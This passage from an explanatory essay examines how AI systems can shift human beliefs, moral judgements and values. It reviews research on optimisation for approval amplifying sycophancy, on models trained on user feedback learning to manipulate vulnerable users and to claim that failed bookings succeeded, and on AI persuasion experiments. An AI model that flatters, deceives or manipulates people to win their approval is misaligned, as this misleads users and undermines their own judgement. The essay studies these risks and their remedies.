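A small change to the worked example shows how searching more plans can lead to a worse one being chosen. The standard deviations stay at 10 for quality and 20 for appeal, but one presentation in 10,000 now contains something nearly everyone finds irresistible, worth 200 extra points of appeal and no extra quality. Among 1,000 candidates, there is about a 10 percent chance that any of them has it, and the winner's quality averages about 13. Among 100,000 candidates, about ten have it and one of those almost certainly wins, with an average quality of about 7.

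The forum contributor therefore recommended searching less hard. People could choose at random among the worlds they would call really good, or take the first acceptable one. In the example, taking the first plan rated at least 30 points above average gives an average quality of about 8 and picks an irresistible presentation about once in 900 tries. That is much safer than searching 100,000 plans, but it gives up some of the quality that a search of 1,000 would find. A commenter pointed out that accepting a lower rating doesn't by itself make a world better in the ways the rating ignores.

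People could also limit the number of options. The contributor noted that 25 yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future give only about 33 million possible worlds, and thought a marketing world was unlikely to be among so few. That depends on how rare marketing worlds are. If one option in 10,000 were irresistible, as in the example, 33 million options would include more than 3,000 irresistible ones. The terms of a treaty may allow few enough combinations for this to work, but there are practically unlimited ways to present a treaty.

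### Consent without lies or threats

Requiring free consent may not rule out the worst kinds of appeal. Participants in another forum discussion considered an AI that must obtain uncoerced consent before carrying out a plan, and one argued that coercion is a matter of degree. Even under a ban on lies, threats, addiction and misleading omissions, the AI could present its plan in a way that made people accept it fairly easily. It might explain something alien through a familiar analogy, or introduce it so gradually that no single step seemed large. It might also offer an overwhelming pleasure as a real benefit of accepting the plan.

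Another participant agreed that such an AI could use methods that would horrify people if they thought about them, but doubted that horror is reason enough to reject a method. The doubt is reasonable, since dissecting corpses once horrified many people and medicine now relies on it. But a minister's horror would still show that their consent depended partly on ignorance if they would withdraw it on learning how the AI had obtained it.

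Selection makes gradual introduction harder to police, because it can produce a successful sequence that nobody designed. Suppose a developer tests hundreds of sequences of briefings on ministers' advisers and keeps the one that leads most advisers to agree. That sequence might begin with vaccines for piglets and end, six briefings later, with a total ban. Every statement in it could be true, so a reviewer looking for lies or threats would find nothing to remove.

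An AI assistant could warn people that a letter's argument was one-sided, perhaps by pointing out that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite. But people can also fall for bad counterarguments. One sceptic of this idea noted that the warning might then apply to almost every letter, and that reading the counterarguments could make things worse.

### From choosing outputs to training on them

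Developers also train models on people's ratings, which affects everything the models write afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. They also analysed the simpler method of generating *N* answers and keeping the best-rated. For any trait an answer may have, the change in how often it appears is:

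*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*ᴺ⁻¹)

Here *g* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *U* is the share of the model's possible answers that rate no higher than that answer. The covariance is positive when *U*ᴺ⁻¹ is higher on average for answers with the trait than for answers without it.

Suppose 20 percent of presentations flatter the reader, and these have an average *U* of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for all presentations. The covariance for *N* = 2 is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. Keeping the better-rated of two presentations raises the share that flatter by twice that, from 20 to 28 percent. As *N* grows, the result depends more on which traits are common among the highest-rated presentations.

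To test real reward models, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Selecting by score from more candidates increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. Selection for approval can therefore make a model more honest when the ratings favor honesty.

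One conjecture is that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. This would matter for a plan that depends on agreement, because the governments an AI writes to also judge what it writes.

El and Zou's training on winning messages closely resembles the opening example. For Qwen, the second of their two models, this training raised the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, although the pitches won almost no extra sales. The increase is small, but it suggests that selection can spread a harmful trait that brings little benefit even to the seller. In the social media task, El and Zou used a second method that also trained Qwen to predict the audience's reasons. Qwen then won about 57.5 percent of its matchups against the untrained version, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66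 to 4.79 percent.

Through training, a model can also learn which people are easiest to influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes small models trained on simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. In conversations resembling therapy, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language hardly detected the change.

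Attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. In another task, the model learned to tell users that a failed travel booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of travelling. Banning lies and threats could similarly lead an AI to other forms of manipulation.

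Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it often described manipulating users for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer. Still, the training may have produced a model that intends to manipulate people, at least in the sense of planning around its effect on them, even though nobody wanted it to. But the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which flawed feedback would reward harm.

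### Approval in real conversations

In the largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, moral judgements that don't reflect their own values, or actions that conflict with those values. They call this the *potential* for disempowerment, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person values or did afterwards.

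| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Most common form | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI may distort the user's beliefs | Confirming what the user already thinks | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Passing judgement on someone's character | None found |
| Action | The user leaves decisions that involve values to the AI | Writing a complete message for the user to send | 0.018% |

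Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Each of the other two kinds appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

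In the severe cases of reality distortion, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that spies were following them. It rarely invented these ideas. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it, and built on it. In the cases involving value judgements, users asked questions such as whether they were in the wrong, and seldom challenged the answer. Some people who had sent messages written by the AI later told it that they regretted sending them and that it "wasn't me".

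Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that someone's judgements or actions had gone against their own values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret. Ratings may therefore be of some use for detecting cases where people regret what they did, but of much less use where people have come to believe something false.

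These data can't show that the distortion caused the higher ratings. People who want confirmation may give generous ratings to almost any friendly answer, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and the people who leave ratings may not be typical. Potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations over the year, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was new models, different users, or people becoming more willing to confide in an AI.

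The counts are uncertain too. An AI model classified the conversations, and over 95 percent of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's. Because severe cases make up less than a tenth of a percent of conversations, even a small error rate can noticeably change their number. The counts may also be too low, because the study covered only single conversations and missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. It also covered only Claude. Although it found people leaving moral judgements to an AI, it provides no direct evidence that their values changed.

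A final test makes the findings less alarming. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and chose among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more candidates did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. A reward model trained with some care may therefore avoid the bias in raw user ratings, but this one did not correct the behaviour.

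### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. They prove that it does this while changing the trained model as little as possible.

The method doesn't remove existing sycophancy. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a model can take sides through selective framing, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Applying the method to values would be harder still, because a developer can check whether a user is wrong about a fact but has no comparable way to check how much a minister should care about pigs.

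A different remedy is to collect ratings after people have seen the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants on feedback from a simulated customer. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. They then tested the assistants on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
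|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so their immediate ratings would have given little reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence for showing raters the outcome when it is simple and arrives soon, such as whether a television has the resolution the buyer asked for. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of events need better simulations. Resistance to antibiotics develops over decades, so raters of the antibiotic plan would have to trust a forecast. Rating in hindsight would also fail to detect a change in values that people had come to approve of.

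In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead recommend giving approval before anyone knows the outcome. An overseer rates each step by how useful it seems likely to be, and training never rewards the step for what happens afterwards. Suppose an AI helps officials write the criteria for judging antibiotic plans and then writes a plan itself. Ordinary training could teach it to suggest criteria that its own plan will easily meet. Under MONA, it earns approval for the criteria only if they look sensible when it suggests them, so training gives it no reason to tailor them to its later plan.

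Farquhar and colleagues object to basing ratings on outcomes because doing so can again reward multi-step strategies. In one of their tests, such strategies reappeared when approval depended on how a simulated later step turned out. But they say MONA doesn't stop an AI from giving a misleading answer in a single step, and they prove that the AI still has an incentive to influence the approval. MONA may also reduce performance, since an AI won't learn excellent plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance.

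For a plan that depends on agreement, the presentation to governments may be that single step. To check it, a reviewer could have some officials rate only the plan's terms and others rate the same plan with its presentation. The gap between their ratings would roughly measure what the presentation added. That gap would include the effect of any true and useful information in the presentation, so someone would still have to judge how much of it the plan deserved.

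## What experiments show about AI changing beliefs and moral judgements

Researchers can measure an AI's influence by randomly assigning people to talk to a persuasive AI or have a neutral chat. In these experiments, one short conversation often changes what people believe or support, though most of the change fades within months. There is much less evidence that it changes their values.

### Factual beliefs

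*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its usual safeguards removed. Their belief in the theory started at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. The standard GPT-4o was about as effective as this version in both directions. On average, the AI therefore misled people about as effectively as it informed them. However, very large changes were more often towards the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 percent of those who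 heard the case against a theory, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one.

The researchers then gave the standard model a one-line instruction to use only accurate arguments. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. Clearly false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent of the claims it made in favour of the theories. The instruction prevented most of the harm, but an AI that mostly told the truth could still make people more confident of something false, presumably by choosing which truths to mention.

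Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation straight afterwards. In the first experiment, this left people's belief 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but someone trying to mislead 90 governments would not arrange for such a correction.

### Political attitudes

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in a typical condition they moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change.

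The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. They also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This is selection for approval with persuasion as the explicit aim. The method added 2.3 points for the open models they tested, and made a small one at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

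Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Giving it personal information about the people it talked to added less than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

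Some of the weakest instructions were those that dealt most directly with people's values. Models were less persuasive than with the basic instruction when they were told to reframe an issue in moral terms or to use deep canvassing, a method based on long, sympathetic conversations about people's own experiences. An AI that needed quick agreement to its antibiotic plan would therefore have more reason to try to change people's beliefs about resistance than their moral standards.

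However, the more persuasive models were often less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but the share for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when it concentrated on facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, which the researchers estimated would move people 15.9 points, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. False claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, a model gets more claims wrong when it has to produce many quickly.

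Voters' choice of president is harder to shift than their opinions on policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. Both versions of the AI had the most effect on people who initially preferred the other candidate. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement.

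Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and one in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects were above ten points. Voters presumably had less settled opinions about psychedelics than about Trump. Their opinions about farm antibiotics are probably also less settled, at least until a political party takes up the issue.

Again, most of the AI's claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts. An AI that argued for the same treaty in 90 countries might also make less accurate claims in some countries than in others, without anyone intending it.

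### AI against expert persuaders

A plan's opponents would have experienced campaigners, so it matters whether an AI can be more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people who tried to change others' minds about UK policies.

| Persuader | Average shift in attitude (points out of 100) |
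|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. Still, the AI's estimated effect was larger than any human persuader's. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

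The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

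In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The fading seems to slow over time. If people had kept losing about 60 percent of the remaining change every month, as the 2025 study's results for GPT-4o suggest, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. But the two studies used different models and issues, and the true change left after ten months could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. So a small part of the change may last, but this is weak evidence of how much.

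### Moral judgements

Experiments on moral judgements come closer to testing people's values than experiments on policy opinions do.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another a teacher hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the person talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again.

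The chatbot discussed four of the scenarios with each person and tried to shift their ratings without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
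| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. These ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversation, but overall there was no significant effect two weeks later. The exception was people whom the chatbot had pushed to be stricter, who wanted more punishment at the follow-up than at the start. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot was instructed to change judgements of immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists treat the two as separate. Still, people who had adopted a more lenient standard might be expected to want a lighter punishment too, and these participants did not.

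The design makes the main result difficult to interpret. The chatbot argued for a stricter view when the first rating was below 5 and a more lenient one when it was above 5. Ratings would tend to move in those directions anyway because of *regression to the mean*. An extreme rating is often partly due to chance, such as a bad mood, so the same person's next rating tends to be less extreme. This effect isn't visible in the table's averages for scenarios with neutral chats, because those scenarios include both high and low first ratings. Their average started near the midpoint, and movements in opposite directions would largely cancel out.

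One of the study's measures has the same problem. Teng and colleagues calculated a persuasion index by dividing the change in a rating by the first rating. For scenarios the chatbot discussed, a change in the direction it argued for counted as positive, whether up or down. For neutral chats, only an increase counted as positive. Suppose two people first give ratings of 3 and 8, and each rating then moves one point towards the middle by chance. The index averages 0.23 if the chatbot had argued for those changes and 0.10 if the chats were neutral, even though the chatbot persuaded no one in either case.

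Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean in their supplement, where they split the neutral scenarios into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five-minute chat. The ratings that the chatbot had tried to shift did change, and by significantly more than the neutral ones (p = 0.045 for shifts towards leniency and 0.008 for shifts towards strictness). This is a reasonable defence of the immediate effect, although the lenient result is only just significant.

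The evidence is much less convincing for the effect after two weeks. By then, the high ratings in the neutral group had also fallen significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. This suggests that the difference between the groups shrank, although the researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted. A better test would compare each group's total change from the first rating to the last, but the supplement doesn't report one.

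A rough calculation suggests that regression could explain more than half of the two-week change towards stricter views, and possibly nearly all of it. If regression accounted for the whole fall in the high ratings, from 7.5 to 6.8, the same proportional shift towards the average would raise the low ratings from 3.2 to between 4.1 and 4.6, compared with the actual figure of 4.7. The lower estimate assumes an average of 5.6, the neutral scenarios' starting point, and the higher one assumes 6.1, roughly the average first rating that the researchers report elsewhere.

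The neutral chats also don't show whether the chatbot's arguments had any effect, since thinking through a difficult case with anyone for five minutes might make people's ratings more moderate. Because the chatbot nearly always argued for ratings nearer the middle of the scale, the study can't show whether it could turn a moderate opinion into an extreme one.

Teng and colleagues also chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated as moderately immoral, without much confidence. That made sense for detecting an effect, but such judgements are probably easier to change than firm convictions. The researchers say participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, and their evidence is that participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still like it.

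In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by choosing the direction of influence at random. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and another to reason from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more.

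The two groups began with nearly the same views. Right after the discussions, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't explain these gaps because it would affect both groups equally. This is much better evidence than Teng and colleagues provide that an AI can shift moral judgements for at least two weeks. However, the participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may simply have remembered what they had concluded with the chatbot.

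A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change spread to other questions. After the dilemmas, people rated 11 policies that the chatbot hadn't discussed, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The chatbot that reasoned from rules made people rely more on rules, and the one that reasoned from consequences made them rely more on consequences. The researchers' statistical model linked the greater reliance on rules to lower support for almost every policy, but it didn't link the greater reliance on consequences to a change in support for any of them.

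These links are less certain than the effects on the dilemmas, because they depend on the model's assumption that the change in moral thinking changed people's opinions of the policies. If that assumption is right, changing values would be an unreliable way to win support for a plan. An AI that got ministers to take moral rules more seriously might make them warier of any new restriction, including the limits on antibiotics that the AI itself proposed.

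### Getting people to act

A plan also needs people to act, and getting them to act is a different task from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

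A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed people's attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment (16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies, which could include helping people plan exactly when and how to act or asking for small commitments first, produced the most (23.7 points).

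The AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who didn't already support a cause, but the signatures it got came mostly from existing supporters. In the antibiotic example, an AI might therefore raise participation a good deal by helping sympathetic governments act, without changing anyone's values. This may be the most useful kind of influence on a country that has promised to cut antibiotic use but hasn't done so.

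In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children each asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

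No experiment has yet shown that a conversation with an AI can persuade people to do anything as demanding as giving up antibiotics on a pig farm, which requires the farmer to spend money and change the daily work for years. By comparison, signing a petition takes a minute, and giving away part of a small bonus costs almost nothing.

### From a rating to a value

To show that someone's values have changed, an experiment has to test both how long the change lasts and whether it spreads to new questions. Teng and colleagues tested how long the effect lasted, but only on the same scenarios. Lyu and colleagues tested duration in one experiment and spread in another, but in the second, people rated the policies right after the conversation. Neither study shows a change that both spread to new questions and lasted.

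A stronger experiment would have an AI discuss one subject with people and then measure their views on other subjects months later. For instance, the AI might argue that people owe as much to strangers abroad as to their neighbours, using antibiotic resistance as its example. Six months later, different researchers could ask the same people about flood relief or vaccine exports. If their answers had shifted relative to a control group's, that would be good evidence of a change in values.

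Existing experiments may also miss slower effects. They test one conversation or a few, while many people talk to the same AI every day and some already ask it to make moral judgements for them. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations maintain or strengthen the effects. The effects might add up over a year, or people might get used to the AI's arguments and stop responding to them.

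### Persuading the world

Almost everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid. In the contest with experts, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to discuss farm antibiotics with a chatbot for that long outside an experiment.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. At that price, using AI to persuade a million voters in each of 90 countries would cost roughly $4.3 to $6.7 billion. Costs vary between countries and the estimate dates from 2025, but it suggests that AI had made mass persuasion somewhat cheaper without making it easy.

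People who do pay attention may distrust what they hear. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT, when arguing for the views of academic economists, was less persuasive if people thought it was politically biased. Opponents of the antibiotic plan could exploit this by calling the AI a mouthpiece for rich countries. Labelling a message as AI-written seems to matter less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not reduce persuasion.

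Opponents could also use their own AI. In Lin and colleagues' study, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump models both moved people towards their candidates, so in a real election their effects would partly cancel out. The small model's results in the 2025 study suggest that a farmers' union or a drug company wouldn't need the best AI to compete. But no one has shown that the better argument would win. Costello and colleagues' correction worked very well, but participants received it last and learned from it that the first AI had misled them, which real opponents would struggle to prove.

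Competition does less to protect people if one company controls the system they already use. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could decide which positions their models argue for. Teng and colleagues cite estimates of about 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. A company with that many users doesn't have to pay to reach them, and no rival takes part in their conversations with its chatbot.

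Even so, the effect on a whole country could be small. If a chatbot discussed the plan once with one in ten adults and moved them as much as the AI moved people in the contest with experts, average support would rise by about 1.3 points at first. Five to ten months later, it would be about 0.2 points above where it started. That would matter only where opinion was very evenly divided. But if the same chatbot did this everywhere, it would shift opinion in many countries at once, which could help a plan that needed the support of just a few more countries.

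An AI might do better to focus on persuading the officials who decide, but none of these experiments tested ministers or their advisers. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), but still substantial. An adviser also has colleagues who disagree and months to check the AI's claims, so results from strangers in a single online chat may overstate how persuasive an AI would be in a ministry.

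Timing may matter as much as the size of the effect. If 90 parliaments vote on the treaty within a month of a campaign, much of the change in opinion may remain, and the treaty will stay in force after that change fades. Compliance is harder to secure because farmers and governments would have to follow the rules for years after most of the AI's influence had worn off. By then, their attitudes might depend more on their experience of living under the rules than on what the AI had told them.

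## Whether carrying out a plan changes values by itself

A farmer who has never discussed antibiotics with an AI may still think differently about them after twenty years under a ban. Some people conclude that an AI's plans inevitably change values, even if the AI persuades nobody. Kanwal and Tran (2026) come close to this view in *Constructive Alignment*, where they write that AI systems' role in shaping preferences and values becomes unavoidable as the systems become more capable, personalised and persistent.

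### Three versions of the claim

The claim could mean any of the following:

- *Some change*: someone's values end up different from what they would have been without the plan.
- *Foreseeable change*: the evidence available beforehand was good enough to predict which way values would move.
- *Chosen change*: the AI compared how different plans would affect values, and picked one at least partly for that reason.

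A plan that reaches enough people will almost certainly change the values of some of them. If a plan affected 8 billion people and had a one-in-a-million chance of changing each person's values, it would change the values of about 8,000 people. A popular television series could have the same effect, so we learn little about AI from this.

Foreseeable change matters more, because governments could consider it before agreeing to a plan. Chosen change would let an AI influence what people value without persuading them, but the AI would have to foresee the change to choose its direction.

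### New options and new habits

Suppose 90 countries adopt the version of the antibiotic plan that supplies vets and vaccines first. In a village without a vet, a farmer who put antibiotics in the feed had few alternatives, and the neighbours had little reason to object. Once a vet visits every month, the same act starts to look careless. It has become reasonable to expect more of the farmer, even though nobody has argued for a stricter standard.

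Philosophers of technology call this kind of process *techno-moral change*, a term associated with Tsjalling Swierstra. A common example is the contraceptive pill, which let people have sex with little risk of pregnancy and so weakened one practical reason for confining sex to marriage.

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra group the causes of such change by whether a technology alters how people make decisions, how they relate to one another, or how they perceive a situation. The vet's visits could alter all three, because they give the farmer a new choice and a professional to answer to, and draw attention to crowding that antibiotics had made tolerable.

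The resulting changes in values can also differ in kind. Ibo van de Poel distinguishes cases where a new value appears from cases where an old one becomes more or less important, or where people come to understand it differently. Under the antibiotic plan, keeping drugs effective for later generations might become a duty in its own right. People might also give animal health more weight against cheap food, or come to think that "good farming" means keeping animals well enough not to need the drugs. This philosophical work relies mostly on historical and imagined cases, so it is better at explaining how a plan could change values than at showing how often that happens.

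New routines can also affect what people want. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people who have made a choice come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A farmer with no firm opinion about medicated feed might try the vaccines and grow to prefer them. But a farmer who hates the ban and follows it only because it is the law has not made a choice in the same sense.

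Tools matter too, because they direct people's attention. A screen showing the coughing rate for a whole shed encourages a farmer to think about the herd, while a vet examining one sow encourages the farmer to think about that sow.

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They describe abstract values as relatively persistent. Much of the research they review concerns the other three layers, so it is better evidence that AI will unavoidably influence people's preferences than that it will unavoidably influence their values.

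### Dearer meat and a fine for being late

If farms need more space and labour to manage without antibiotics, meat will cost more. Families who then eat pork less often may find it easier to think about how pigs live, because they have less reason to avoid the subject. Or they may resent the plan and start to see cheap meat as something their government owes them. We can't predict which from the price rise alone.

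Governments might also charge farmers a fee for each dose they give to a healthy animal. A field experiment suggests this could backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait whenever parents came late. They counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly selected centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. After twelve weeks, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

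| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine at six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine, and it stayed high after the fine had gone.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. One is that the fine changed only what parents believed about the penalty for lateness. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so they may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen.

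The other explanation is that parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, but the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy, and they still saw it that way when the price fell to zero. That would be a narrow change in a social norm. The study didn't test whether these parents judged anything else differently, and it followed them for only four weeks after the fine ended.

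Some later results differ from Haifa's. When other researchers asked people to imagine being in the parents' position, fines made them expect to be late less often, and the effect disappeared when the imaginary fine was removed. A French city that fined late parents also got the opposite result. It had included parents in a working group on the scheme and justified the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude children as a last resort.

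A fee on antibiotics might therefore make farmers feel entitled to use them, or it might reinforce the idea that they shouldn't. The outcome could depend on the size of the fee and how governments explain it. A planner who knows only that a plan includes a fee has little basis for predicting how the fee will affect norms.

### A title to the land

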